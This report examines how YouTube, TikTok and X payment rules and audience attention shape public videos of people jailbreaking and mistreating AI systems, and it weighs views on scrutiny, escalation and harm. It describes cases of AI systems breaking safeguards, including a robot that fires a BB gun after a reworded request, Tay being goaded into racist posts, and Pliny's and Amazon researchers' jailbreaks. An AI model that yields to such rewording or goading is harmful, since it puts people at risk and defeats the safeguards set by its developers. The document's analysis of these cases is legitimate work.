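# How attention and pay shape public videos of people jailbreaking and mistreating AI

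## What these videos are and how they earn money

People publish videos and posts in which they push artificial intelligence (AI) systems into misbehaving, or insult and attack them. In one clip from late 2025, the host of the YouTube channel InsideAI gave a BB gun to a humanoid robot, which he presented as running on ChatGPT, and asked it to shoot him. The robot refused, but fired at his chest after he reworded the request.

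These videos show three kinds of activity. The first is jailbreaking, which means getting an AI system to produce something its safeguards are meant to refuse, as in the InsideAI clip. The second is mistreatment, where the video's appeal is watching a person insult, torment or physically attack a chatbot or robot. In September 2025, for example, the streamer IShowSpeed hit and choked a humanoid robot called Rizzbot in front of a live audience. The third is goading, which means provoking a system into rude, false or alarming behaviour, whether or not a safeguard breaks. In March 2016, Twitter users goaded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, into posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Many videos combine these activities. Someone who shouts at a voice assistant until it swears back has mistreated and goaded it, and may have jailbroken it too.

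Security staff and researchers also attack AI systems to find faults that can then be fixed, which they call red-teaming. Some companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who privately report faults that fall within stated rules. The techniques can be the same as in a jailbreak video, but a bounty pays for a report, while a video platform pays according to how many people watch.

The economist Herbert Simon described the scarcity behind that second kind of payment in 1971, in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. He argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" and people have to ration what they have. Simon was writing about organizations. The term "attention economy" extends his reasoning to media, and means a market in which platforms, advertisers and creators compete for people's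 limited attention. A creator is anyone who publishes videos, streams or posts to an audience, for money or not. A person scrolling through a feed may have half an hour to spare and more clips to choose from than anyone could watch in a lifetime. In that competition, a video of a robot with a gun has a clear advantage over one of a robot folding laundry.

Monetization covers every way a creator earns money from that attention, from a share of advertising revenue to gifts from viewers. Demonetization means the platform stops a video or creator from earning money but leaves the content online. Platforms track attention through engagement, which is whatever they count as a response to content, such as watch time, comments, likes and shares. The details differ a good deal between platforms, and several rules changed in 2026 or will change in early 2027.

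### YouTube

YouTube (2026) says more than 3 million creators belong to its Partner Programme, through which it has shared revenue for almost 20 years. When an advertiser pays to run an ad on a long video, YouTube gives the creator 55% of the net revenue. It does not guarantee any particular amount, because the revenue depends on how many ads run and how much advertisers will pay to reach those viewers. Creators can withdraw their earnings once their balance reaches $100, though Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube tests reduced payment threshold for creators*, reported in October that the company was testing a $20 option.

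Shorts, the vertical clips of up to three minutes that play in a scrolling feed, need a different method, because the ads run between clips and no ad belongs to any one of them. YouTube pools the money and divides it in four steps:

1. It adds up the month's revenue from ads in the Shorts feed.
2. It takes out a portion for music licensing and puts the rest into a Creator Pool. A Short with no music contributes all of the revenue associated with its views, a Short with one track contributes half, and a Short with two tracks contributes a third.
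3. Within each country, it allocates the pool according to each creator's share of eligible "engaged views", a count that leaves out people who swipe straight past.
4. It pays the creator 45% of that allocation.

So, for one country and one month:

creator's pay = 0.45 × Creator Pool × (creator's engaged views ÷ all engaged views on paid creators' Shorts)

YouTube illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose Shorts in a country draw 100 million engaged views and £100,000 in advertising, and a fifth of them use one music track. Half of the revenue from that fifth, £10,000, goes to music licensing, which leaves a pool of £90,000. A creator with a million views has 1% of the total, so is allocated £900 and receives 45% of it, £405. Reported rates are many times lower.

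The formula ignores a clip's subject, so a jailbreak and a cake recipe earn the same per view in the same country if both meet the company's guidelines on what is suitable for advertisers. Views of a Short that breaches those guidelines earn nothing. Because the formula pays creators by share, they can earn more from the same advertising revenue only by taking a larger part of the total. If every creator's views double and advertising stays flat, nobody earns more.

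YouTube Premium subscribers see no ads on most videos, and YouTube pays creators from subscription fees instead. It puts 30% of net revenue from Premium and 60% of net revenue from the cheaper Premium Lite into pools that it splits by watch time and views. Creators then receive the same 55% for long videos and 45% for Shorts.

Creators outside the programme receive none of this. The programme has two levels of entry. According to YouTube, the lower level also requires three public uploads in the past 90 days. The higher level gives creators the share of advertising revenue, and its thresholds double for new applicants on 1 February 2027.

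| Level | Subscribers | Watch hours on long videos, past 12 months | Or Shorts views, past 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer payments and shopping features | 500 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| Advertising share, until 31 January 2027 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10 million |
| Advertising share, new applicants from 1 February 2027 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 20 million |

A channel that reaches the thresholds gets a review, which YouTube expects to take about a month, and YouTube can still reject it. Shorts views from before a creator accepted the terms never become eligible for payment. If an unknown creator's first clip of a misbehaving chatbot gets ten million views in the Shorts feed, the creator gets no advertising money from it. YouTube may run ads on the clip, and it keeps that revenue or spends it on music licences. The clip can still bring the creator subscribers and most of the way into the programme, which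 gives them a good reason to make another. From February, a newcomer will need twenty million views to qualify.

From the same date, even existing members will earn from Shorts in a given month only if their channels have had at least 10 million qualified Shorts views over a 90-day period. At the reported rates below, 10 million views bring in between $300 and $1,000, so the rule mostly cuts off channels that were making less than about $330 a month from Shorts. A channel with nine million views would need only one more Short with a million views to be paid for all of its Shorts.

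### TikTok

TikTok's reward for a video depends on more than its view count. TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024) lists four measures that set the reward: originality, play duration, search value and audience engagement. Play duration combines how long people watch with how many reach the end, search value reflects how well the video matches what users are looking up, and audience engagement includes likes, comments and shares. TikTok pays extra based on how much advertising the creator's audience watches. Creators must be at least 18 and have at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. The Blog Herald's *TikTok's Creator Rewards Program and YouTube's new watch-hour wall* (2026) reports that these thresholds still apply.

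Only videos longer than a minute qualify, so a twenty-second clip of a robot falling down the stairs earns nothing from this programme, however many people see it. Even for longer videos, TikTok doesn't count views shorter than five seconds or views outside the For You feed, the stream of videos it selects for each user, according to Influencer Marketing Hub's *TikTok Creator Rewards Program*.

If TikTok's reward depends partly on how many viewers finish a video, a creator can earn more by showing the chatbot refuse repeatedly and saving the moment it gives in for the end. Because search value also counts, a clip about a new chatbot is worth more in the week when many people are searching for it. TikTok presumably didn't intend either effect for videos about AI, and a cooking video with a surprise at the end benefits in the same way.

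### X

X, formerly Twitter, replaced its payment scheme in September 2026, so many published descriptions of how it pays are out of date. The old scheme, Creator Revenue Sharing, began in July 2023. To join, an account needed a paid subscription, 500 verified followers and 5 million impressions (times its posts appeared on someone's screen) within three months, according to X's *Creator Revenue Sharing*. Mercante (2026), in *X creates a new revenue model for creators*, points out that an account could earn money under the old scheme even by recycling other people's posts or by ragebaiting (posting things to make people angry).

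X's *Original Content Rewards Program* describes the replacement. Applicants still need a paid subscription and 500 verified followers, who in practice are mostly people who pay for X. They also need 500,000 impressions from verified users in the Home Timeline, the main feed, over the past 90 days. X pays accepted applicants for "qualified impressions". An impression qualifies only when a paying subscriber has at least half of the post visible in the Home Timeline, and each subscriber counts once per post. X pays every two weeks, with a minimum of $30.

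The new rules exclude copied or lightly altered material from payment, along with compilations that add no substantial new perspective. They also exclude posts that are misleading, potentially harmful to viewers, or marked with a helpful Community Note, a correction that other users write and rate. A creator who fakes a chatbot's failure could therefore lose the payment if others expose the trick. Commentary counts as original, so someone who analyzes a jailbreak video or thoughtfully denounces it can also earn from the attention.

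### Gifts, memberships and sponsors

Viewers pay creators directly through livestreams and subscriptions. On YouTube, a viewer can buy a Super Chat, a message that stands out in the chat beside a live broadcast, and the creator gets 70% of the net revenue. Creators get the same share from channel memberships, which are monthly subscriptions to a single creator, and from the smaller tips that YouTube sells as Super Stickers and Super Thanks. Buffer's *What You Need to Know About the TikTok Creator Rewards Program* lists LIVE Gifts and subscriptions among TikTok's versions. A LIVE Gift is a virtual item that a viewer buys and sends to the streamer during a broadcast.

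In live videos of mistreatment, a viewer can use a paid message to propose what should happen next to the robot in the room, so the streamer receives the suggestion and the money together. When a streamer earns a share of advertising instead, the advertiser pays without knowing what will happen in the video.

Sponsorship works outside these formulas. A brand pays the creator to show or mention a product, at a price they negotiate. Platforms have begun to broker such deals. Mercante describes Creator Connect, a tool that X announced in 2026 to match brands with creators, and YouTube has promised incentives for brand deals to channels that fall below its new floor for Shorts. But sponsors also care about the content that appears around their products. Media buyers and creators' agents told Mercante that X's sometimes controversial feed makes it less valuable to advertisers and creators than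 other platforms. Sponsors on any platform could be similarly reluctant to work with a creator known for getting chatbots to say vile things, even if the videos get many views.

### What ten million views earn

Rates per view vary by country, season and topic, and platforms seldom publish them. Everything-PR's *TikTok vs Reels vs Shorts* (November 2026) lists $0.03 to $0.10 per thousand views for YouTube Shorts and $0.40 to $1.00 per thousand qualified views for TikTok. According to the same article, Instagram Reels pays creators no share of advertising revenue. For X, Techpoint Africa's *Nigerian creators are turning to rage-bait to cash in on X* (2026) reports about $8.50 per million impressions from verified users. At these rates, ten million views would earn $300 to $1,000 on Shorts, ten million qualified views would earn $4,000 to $10,000 on TikTok, and ten million verified impressions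 would earn about $85 on X.

| What the platform counts | Reported rate | Income from ten million |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube Shorts views | $0.03 to $0.10 per thousand | $300 to $1,000 |
| TikTok qualified views | $0.40 to $1.00 per thousand | $4,000 to $10,000 |
| X impressions from verified users | about $8.50 per million | about $85 |

A long YouTube video can earn much more than a Short because the creator gets 55% of the revenue from its own ads. If those ads netted $4 per thousand views (an illustrative figure), the creator would earn $2.20 per thousand views, or $22,000 for ten million. This is one reason to expect more elaborate productions, with a hired robot and a storyline, to appear as long videos, and short clips to serve partly as advertisements for them.

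The table overstates X's already small payout, because not everyone who sees a post is a paying subscriber. If one in ten of a post's ten million viewers subscribes, the post earns $8.50, which is less than the minimum payout. At that rate of $8.50 per million verified impressions, the 500,000 an account needs to apply are worth $4.25, and it takes about 3.5 million to reach $30. Creators also have to buy a subscription, which costs roughly $38 to $200 a year in Europe, according to PPC Land (2026). Even ten million verified impressions might not cover the most expensive one.

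Techpoint Africa's figure is uncertain because it is one outlet's estimate, dates from before X cut some payouts in 2026, and applies to a scheme that has since closed. X doesn't state a rate for the new scheme. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, ten million verified impressions would earn $850, about what a Short makes from the same number of ordinary views. That is still little money for a clip with an audience most creators will never reach.

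Posting jailbreaks on X is therefore a poor way to earn money from the platform itself. Followers and standing look more valuable. Part of their value is financial, because every programme described above requires a following, and a following also brings in members, gifts and sponsors. A single viewer who spends $10 on a Super Chat leaves the creator with as much as $7, and a Short needs between 70,000 and 230,000 views to earn that. An audience that returns can therefore be worth far more than a large one that watches once. Apart from the money, people also enjoy being known among their peers as the first to break a new model. Payment rules alone cannot show how much each motive matters.

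Some creators do earn large sums. *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*, an NPR story published by Michigan Public, profiles Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old student in the Philippines who makes short AI-generated cartoons about a kitten. In his best month on YouTube he earned $9,000, more than a year's pay in the entry-level jobs he expected to find after graduating. At the Shorts rates above, that would take 90 to 300 million views in a month. The figure is believable because his channel had nearly 500 million views in total, but that total also indicates that such months must be rare. The source of the money also matters, as does where the creator lives, because $300 for a clip is a good week's wage in some countries but a small sum in others.

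### Why a hostile comment still helps

Many people who respond to these videos do so to object, calling the creator cruel, irresponsible or a fraud. In most cases their objections help the video. TikTok's formula adds up likes, comments and shares, all of which raise a video's value, and TikTok describes no deduction for comments that condemn the video. YouTube pays creators based on views and watch time, so a comment earns nothing in itself, but a viewer who watches to the end in disgust sees the same ads as one who enjoys the video. YouTube presents its 2027 changes to Shorts as a way to reward creators who "drive conversation and engagement", a description that also covers arguments in the comments.

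Reports conflict on whether X pays creators for replies. Social Media Today reported in April 2026 that X could not distinguish between types of engagement, so any interaction, from a comment to a like, would raise a creator's pay. PPC Land had reported in January that X no longer paid for replies, only for views by subscribers in their Home feeds. X's own rules support PPC Land's account of direct payment, and the scheme in force since September also counts only views by subscribers in the Home Timeline. An angry reply can still raise a creator's pay indirectly if it helps the post reach more of those feeds. Techpoint Africa describes creators in Nigeria who acted on this theory, posting provocative opinions about marriage or tribal identity because each furious reply and quote post added impressions.

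Creators are aware of this. Garilao told NPR that comments accusing him of making slop used to upset him. Now he marks them with a heart and thanks the commenters for their engagement.

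## Four views of what the videos do

Appalled viewers can earn a creator as much as delighted ones, so a video's income is a poor guide to whether it does any good. People who have thought about AI failures, prank videos or cruelty to robots take roughly four views on whether such videos do good. Some see breaking AI in public as a form of scrutiny. Others think platforms draw creators into ever riskier stunts, others that mistreating a lifelike machine matters in itself, and others that the clips are mostly noise. Hardly any of these people were writing specifically about paid videos, so applying their arguments to them often takes an extra step of reasoning.

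### Public scrutiny

OpenAI released GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. At 2:29 p.m., someone calling himself Pliny the Prompter posted on X a way around the model's safeguards. Pliny, who also goes by Pliny the Liberator, has done the same to most leading models. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), he said he hated being told he couldn't do something and hoped to spread awareness of what AI could really do. He called public red-teaming "a public service" and said that "in a way we're helping do their job for them".

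A company that sells a chatbot has little incentive to publicize its failures, and customers can't look inside the system to find them. If an outsider breaks the chatbot in public, people learn about a failure the company might never have announced. If the outsider also publishes the method, others can check the result.

Alex Albert made a similar case a year earlier, when he was a 22-year-old computer science student running Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. He told Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, that getting a forbidden answer felt like unlocking the next level. In an April 2023 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*, he placed himself in the "sunlight's the best disinfectant" camp and said he didn't want only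 a group of 200 researchers to be discussing these failures. He also called jailbreaks "the clickbait of the AI world" because people click to see ChatGPT say something outrageous, then find there is much more to understand. He said something similar had happened to him. His argument comes close to a defence of the attention economy, because it credits outrageous clips with attracting people who would never read a technical report.

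Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) make a more formal case for outside testing in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They point out that leading companies' terms of service prohibit independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Companies had already suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and other researchers feared lawsuits. As a result, some chose tamer subjects or shared their findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues want companies to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith research.

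Under a definition of good faith adapted from the US Department of Justice's, a tester must take care to avoid harming anyone and must use the findings primarily to promote security or safety. The creator of a jailbreak video that harmed nobody could still fail to meet this definition if they mainly wanted views.

The threat of suspension probably deters careful testers more than it deters performers. Pliny told VentureBeat that AI companies had warned him several times but never banned him. Someone who works under a pseudonym can often open another account, while an academic in the middle of a study has more to lose from a suspension.

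Official testing has critics too. In March 2023 Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village at the hacker convention Def Con, helped lead a workshop in which community college students tried to hack an AI model. US officials took an interest, and Fortune's *White House is working with hackers to jailbreak ChatGPT's safeguards* (2023) describes how conversations there grew into a proposal for testing AI language models. By 2025, according to Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025), Cattell was calling red-teaming "B.S." because he thought the processes for monitoring flaws in AI models were flawed. His complaint strengthens the case for better outside testing, but it doesn't imply that viral clips would provide it.

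Pliny told VentureBeat that red-teaming offers the best chance of finding harmful faults and patching them, but he also said that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks. If so, his posts may have informed the public about the faults without getting them fixed.

### An escalation trap

Moses (2026) argues in *Does YouTube's Algorithm Reward Risky Prank Content?* that platforms push creators towards harm, drawing on his time working on harmful and dangerous videos in YouTube's trust and safety team. He says that viewers tire of seeing the same prank and that YouTube's recommendations favour novelty, so creators compete by making each stunt slightly newer and more provocative than the last. These "micro-escalations", as he calls them, can lead from taking over a shop's intercom to staging fake thefts and kidnappings, and then to provoking strangers who may respond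 with violence.

YouTube bans pranks that make people believe they are in imminent danger, but it allows milder ones and makes exceptions for artistic value. Moses thinks this is a defensible rule for deciding what to remove, but he objects that YouTube also recommends and rewards the videos it allows. He accepts that the law generally protects a platform's decisions about what to promote, but notes that some US courts have allowed claims that platforms' recommendations contributed to the deaths of minors to proceed.

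This can happen even if nobody wants the harm. A prankster who would be content to stop at the intercom loses viewers to one who goes further, and then has to choose between a smaller audience and a riskier stunt. YouTube adds to the pressure by paying Shorts creators according to their share of views.

Moses writes about pranks and never mentions AI, so applying his argument to AI is an inference. If it holds, viewers who have heard several chatbots swear will want something stronger. A jailbreaker might then ask how to make a weapon, and a streamer who has been insulting a robot might start hitting it. But a prank usually involves an unsuspecting person who can get hurt or fight back, while a chatbot video may involve only its creator. The danger to other people depends on whether someone uses the chatbot's output or whether the robot can do physical damage.

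Moses supports his argument with experience and examples rather than measurements. He reports that the milder pranksters get tens of thousands of views within hours, and that a more aggressive channel normally gets about a hundred thousand in a day. These rates could be similar, so the figures don't show that YouTube rewards the riskier videos more.

### Mistreatment matters

The robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video in which employees kicked a dog-like robot called Spot to show that it could regain its balance. Many viewers were horrified because it looked like cruelty to an animal. MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature* recounts the episode and reports that Kate Darling, who studies people's relationships with robots, is concerned about "what happens to us if we kick the robots".

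In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Kate Darling*, Darling said she wanted to know whether abusing a robot desensitizes the person who does it. She said she wasn't worried about harm to the robot, because robots weren't yet as smart as insects. In *Robots are already with us*, an article for BBC Science Focus, she likens the concern about desensitization to Immanuel Kant's view of animals. Kant objected to cruelty to animals because he thought it made people crueller, not to protect the animals themselves.

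Darling discussed one of her experiments with Lalji (2015) in *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* The researchers asked people to strike small toy robots called Hexbugs, and people often hesitated longer if they had been given a backstory for the toy. This suggests that people empathize with things that seem lifelike, but it can't show whether hitting a robot makes someone more violent later. Darling writes in her article that research on desensitization has produced no solid answer, and that attacking a robot could even be a healthy outlet for aggression. On the Kantian argument, there is much less to worry about if cruelty to robots doesn't spread to people or animals.

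The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Darling quotes, makes an argument that depends less on that evidence. Vallor works in virtue ethics, which judges a life by the character it develops. She argues that people who spend most of their free time torturing robots aren't living well, because the activity cultivates none of the traits of human excellence. Her point applies even if they never harm a living creature. It could apply to a streamer who attacks robots for a living, and less strongly to someone who watches a two-minute clip.

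Mistreatment might also wrong the machine. A being that can be wronged is called a moral patient, and philosophers disagree about what it takes to be one. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a system card, a long report on a model's testing and behaviour, for two of its Claude models. Willison's weblog page *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"* quotes its statement that the company was "deeply uncertain" whether current or future models might deserve moral consideration, and how anyone would know. Someone who shares that uncertainty has a reason not to torment a chatbot for fun, since the entertainment may not be worth even a small chance of wronging it.

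### Mostly noise

The theory behind the most dismissive view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that the safety of an AI model usually depends on where and how people use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a malicious page. The email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. A model that writes the email has no information about the page behind the link, so it would have to refuse to write emails at all to be sure of never helping a phisher. They therefore want most defences to sit outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of blocked sites.

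Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that red-teaming should give early warning of new things that attackers can do with AI. It shouldn't aim to find out whether someone can misuse a model, because "the answer is always yes". By that standard, a clip in which a chatbot repeats something anyone could find with a search engine adds almost nothing, though they don't discuss such clips and their essay is mainly about misuse that requires no jailbreak. They also recognize exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make in any context. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that it sometimes makes sense to put the safeguard in the model itself.

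AI companies have long tolerated most jailbreaks. In 2023 an OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from the results, though it might ban users who kept breaking its rules. Greg Brockman, the company's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason OpenAI released its models. He also expected the stakes to rise a lot over time.

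On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities and safeguards to restrict their use. Pliny soon announced that he had "liberated" it, and posted screenshots along with what he presented as its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this wasn't a real jailbreak (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). It said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also said that Pliny had talked the model out of some refusals but hadn't disabled the classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for the most dangerous requests. In July, Anthropic wrote that it doesn't try to stop people from extracting system prompts and publishes them itself.

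A different jailbreak had much larger consequences. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks probably isn't possible for any developer at present, and that one narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which announced the end of the restrictions on 30 June, reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

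Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but an outside expert agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, reviewed the report unpaid at Anthropic's request. She described what she saw as "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence, in a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison reproduces.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that involve hacking. It is based on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily they can use it and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores, so a video of it with a million views wouldn't change the rating. If a jailbreak does give them something new, a video that reveals it adds to its severity, because a technique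 that is already public gets the maximum score for how easily attackers can find it.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that every leading model was still vulnerable, but that the time needed to jailbreak some of them had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. If every model can eventually be jailbroken, the effort required is more informative than the fact that someone succeeded. Short clips of successful jailbreaks usually leave out how much effort they took.

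### Which views fit together

Narayanan and Kapoor helped write *A Safe Harbor*. Their essay also recommends that third parties lead red-teaming, because a developer may prefer not to discover a kind of misuse it can't prevent. They can want outsiders to test AI systems and still doubt that one more forbidden answer reveals much.

According to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the notes to a December 2025 interview, Pliny considers guardrails "security theater" and thinks that real security depends on the wider system around a model. Albert thought in 2023 that jailbreaks did no material harm, partly because a determined person could find much of the same information online. He still wanted people to pay attention to them because later models might be more dangerous.

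Someone can accept the escalation argument and still believe the clips are noise, because the two views concern different dangers. Filming a robot firing a BB gun could injure someone's eye even if the video proves almost nothing about AI. Someone could also accept both the escalation argument and the case for public scrutiny if they think the first clips of a new model's failures inform people and later clips are mostly attempts to outdo them.

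People who hold any of these positions can also be concerned about mistreatment. A tester may need to insult a chatbot to find out how it responds, and someone who dislikes this can still think the knowledge justifies it. It is harder to justify a streamer hitting a robot for laughs. One person can also mix the positions, as Pliny does. He told VentureBeat that jailbreaking feels like "liberating the AI", and that removing its "chains" might reduce the chance of a future conflict between humans and sentient AI.

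The views conflict most over what viewers learn. Albert expects an outrageous clip to lead people towards a better understanding of AI. But if the clip shows only something that is true of every model, a viewer who takes it as proof of a special danger has learned something false. Both may well happen, so the disagreement is partly about how many viewers are affected in each way.

### Where they part

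Six questions separate the views. Most are factual, but the fifth is also moral.

1. Does pay cause people to make the videos? The escalation argument assumes that creators respond to rewards, including money. Albert said he did it for fun, and Pliny sat out a $30,000 Anthropic challenge amid a dispute over whether the company would open up the data.
2. Do stunts with AI escalate as prank videos did? Moses's argument predicts that they will if novelty brings in viewers. They may not if creators can get enough novelty from each new model without taking greater risks.
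3. What does a viral clip prove about an AI system? Pliny offers his screenshots as evidence that safeguards don't work, while Anthropic says that some of them don't even show the right model.
4. How do the videos affect what people think of AI risk? They might alert viewers to real dangers, frighten them about trivial ones, or make the whole subject look like a joke.
5. Does it matter if a machine is mistreated for an audience? The answer depends partly on whether cruelty to machines spreads to people and animals, and partly on whether a machine can be a moral patient. If Vallor is right, it could matter even if the answer to both is no.
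6. Do viral failures change what AI companies test and fix? Anthropic trained a new classifier in response to the Amazon report, which was not a viral video. Public scrutiny would be worth much more if a popular clip could have the same effect.

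## Does pay cause people to make them?

Platforms pay roughly in proportion to attention, so creators who want money and creators who want fame have reason to make the same videos, and viewers can't tell the two motives apart. Asking creators helps only a little, since few people will admit that they abused a robot for advertising revenue. Researchers learn more when a platform suddenly changes what it pays, because they can compare creators affected by the change with similar creators who weren't. YouTube has made several such changes since 2015. None of the studies that followed looked at videos about AI, so applying their findings to jailbreaks and robot abuse takes some guesswork.

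### When YouTubers could run more ads

YouTube used to allow only one ad break in videos shorter than ten minutes and unlimited ad breaks in longer ones. Most creators didn't know this. In November 2015 YouTube released a tool for placing ads that made the option obvious, and many creators began uploading videos that ran just past ten minutes.

Kerkhof (2024), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, used this episode to test whether the prospect of more advertising changes what creators make. The working paper version (Kerkhof, 2021) covers 15,877 German YouTubers whose videos had typically been shorter than ten minutes. They uploaded about 1.35 million videos between January 2013 and January 2017.

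She compared creators by how long their videos had been before the change. Comparing those who lengthened their videos with those who didn't could have distorted the result, because the creators most eager for money might also have been the most eager to copy whatever was popular. Someone who usually made nine-minute videos could reach ten minutes by talking a little longer, which wouldn't have been enough for someone who made three-minute videos. Neither had chosen that length with the ten-minute rule in mind, so being close to ten minutes was more or less luck. If the creators who were close then changed their subjects more than the others did, the likely reason was the chance to run more ads.

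Kerkhof measured what the videos were about by the keywords creators attached to them. For each month and category, she ranked keywords by views and called the top 1% mainstream. In Science & Technology in April 2015, for example, the three most viewed were "diy", "homemade" and "selfmade". When creators could run more ads, their videos became about 20 percentage points less likely to have a mainstream keyword, a drop of roughly half. The effect came from creators with at least 1,000 subscribers, presumably because smaller ones had too little to gain from changing their videos.

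Her explanation is that viewers tolerate more ads from a creator with an unusual subject because similar videos are harder to find. If a hundred channels make the same kind of video, a viewer who dislikes the ads on one can go to another. In line with this, she found that creators who could run more ads had a steadier audience afterwards.

Money can therefore greatly change what people put on YouTube. But the keywords in Kerkhof's data don't measure cruelty or danger, so a creator who left the mainstream to repair clocks would count the same as one who left to torment a robot. It is also unclear whether the incentive she found would encourage or discourage AI videos. When many YouTube videos feature a new chatbot, a clip of it swearing may be as mainstream as anything in its category, and the same incentive would then push creators away from making another.

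The explanation also depends on ads annoying viewers and creators controlling those ads. Neither condition holds well for Shorts, where YouTube places the ads between clips. Kerkhof contrasts her finding with that of Sun and Zhu (2013), who studied a Chinese blogging platform where the ads weren't intrusive. Bloggers there moved towards popular topics once they received a share of the ad revenue. Sun and Zhu's finding probably applies better to short clips of misbehaving chatbots. If so, pay draws creators to the systems and stunts that are already getting views, and the feed fills up with copies.

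### When YouTube stopped paying small channels

In 2017, many large advertisers left YouTube after discovering that their ads were running beside extremist and other offensive videos. Creators used the name "Adpocalypse" for the boycott and the stricter rules that followed. In February 2018, YouTube raised the requirement for joining its Partner Programme from 10,000 lifetime views to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year, and removed existing members who fell short.

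Under a new rule, a channel with 950 subscribers lost its pay, while a similar channel with 1,050 could keep it. *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023) compared 484 German channels on either side of the cutoff, all with between 900 and 1,200 subscribers. The two groups had behaved alike in the six months before the rule. In the six months after it, the channels that lost their pay uploaded about 2.8 fewer videos a month, compared with an average of 3.2 for the whole sample. They also used about 25 fewer distinct keywords a month, which suggests that they covered fewer subjects. Likes as a share of all likes and dislikes on their videos were about 5 percentage points lower, though that result is statistically weaker.

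This is weaker evidence that pay keeps people making videos than it first appears, because the pay was so small. YouTube said that 99% of the creators it removed had earned less than $100 in the previous year. A fall of 2.8 videos a month is about 34 a year, so a creator who had earned $100 made one fewer video for about every $3 lost. The channels in the comparison were among the larger ones that YouTube removed, and some may have earned more than $100. Even so, it is hard to believe that many of their creators had been working for the money.

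Abou El-Komboz and colleagues think the creators also minded losing their status. Being a YouTube partner had meant having the company's endorsement, and some creators complained less about the lost income than about being dropped after years of membership. The longer-established half of the channels cut their uploads by about 3.8 videos a month, while the newer half showed no clear change. The researchers see no reason for the established creators to have cared more about money, but those creators had devoted more of themselves to being YouTubers.

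That argument is plausible but rests on little data. Only about a fifth of the 484 channels were above the line, and splitting the sample in half leaves very few to compare. The study also leaves out creators who quit YouTube. About 46% of the channels in the original data were gone by late 2020, although a statistical correction for this didn't change the results.

Channels that made only mainstream videos cut their uploads, while those with at least some niche videos showed no significant fall in uploads or likes. The researchers had expected niche creators to react more strongly, because losing YouTube's endorsement would hurt people who cared about their subject. They concluded that these creators had been making videos for their own enjoyment and carried on. If jailbreakers resemble these hobbyists, demonetizing a small jailbreak channel might save YouTube some embarrassment with advertisers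 but do little to reduce the number of jailbreak videos.

YouTube's 2027 rules could help separate the effects of money and status. From February, a channel whose Shorts fall below the new minimum will stop earning from them, but the rule doesn't remove it from the Partner Programme. If creators just under the minimum cut back as sharply as those of 2018 did, money will look more important than Abou El-Komboz and colleagues suppose, whereas status will look more important if they barely react.

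### Income that YouTube doesn't control

Some creators responded to the Adpocalypse by turning to Patreon, where fans pay a creator a monthly subscription, usually for material that only subscribers can see. No advertiser is involved, and Patreon's rules on content are looser than YouTube's. Andres, Rossi and Tremblay (2023), in *YouTube “Adpocalypse”*, followed more than 11,000 video creators on Patreon from August 2017 to August 2018. They compared the 85% who also linked to a YouTube channel with the rest, whom YouTube's new rules couldn't affect directly.

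After YouTube announced stricter moderation in December 2017, Patreon creators with YouTube channels evidently shifted some of their effort to Patreon, where their income was more secure. They posted more for paying subscribers, while the amount they posted there for free stayed the same. They gained subscribers and income, and their paid posts drew more likes even after the researchers adjusted for the extra posts and subscribers.

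The researchers also ran the post titles through software that scores language for toxicity, or roughly how abusive or hateful it is. Total toxicity on Patreon rose because there were more posts, but the average post was no more toxic than before. ZEW's *Threat of Falling Revenues Drives YouTubers towards Patreon*, a summary from the German economic research institute where one of the researchers works, reports the rise under the heading "Larger audience results in more hate". This is easy to misread as saying that individual posts became more hateful. Titles are also a crude guide to what happens in a video, since a film of someone beating a robot with a chair could be titled "Testing our new robot" and score zero.

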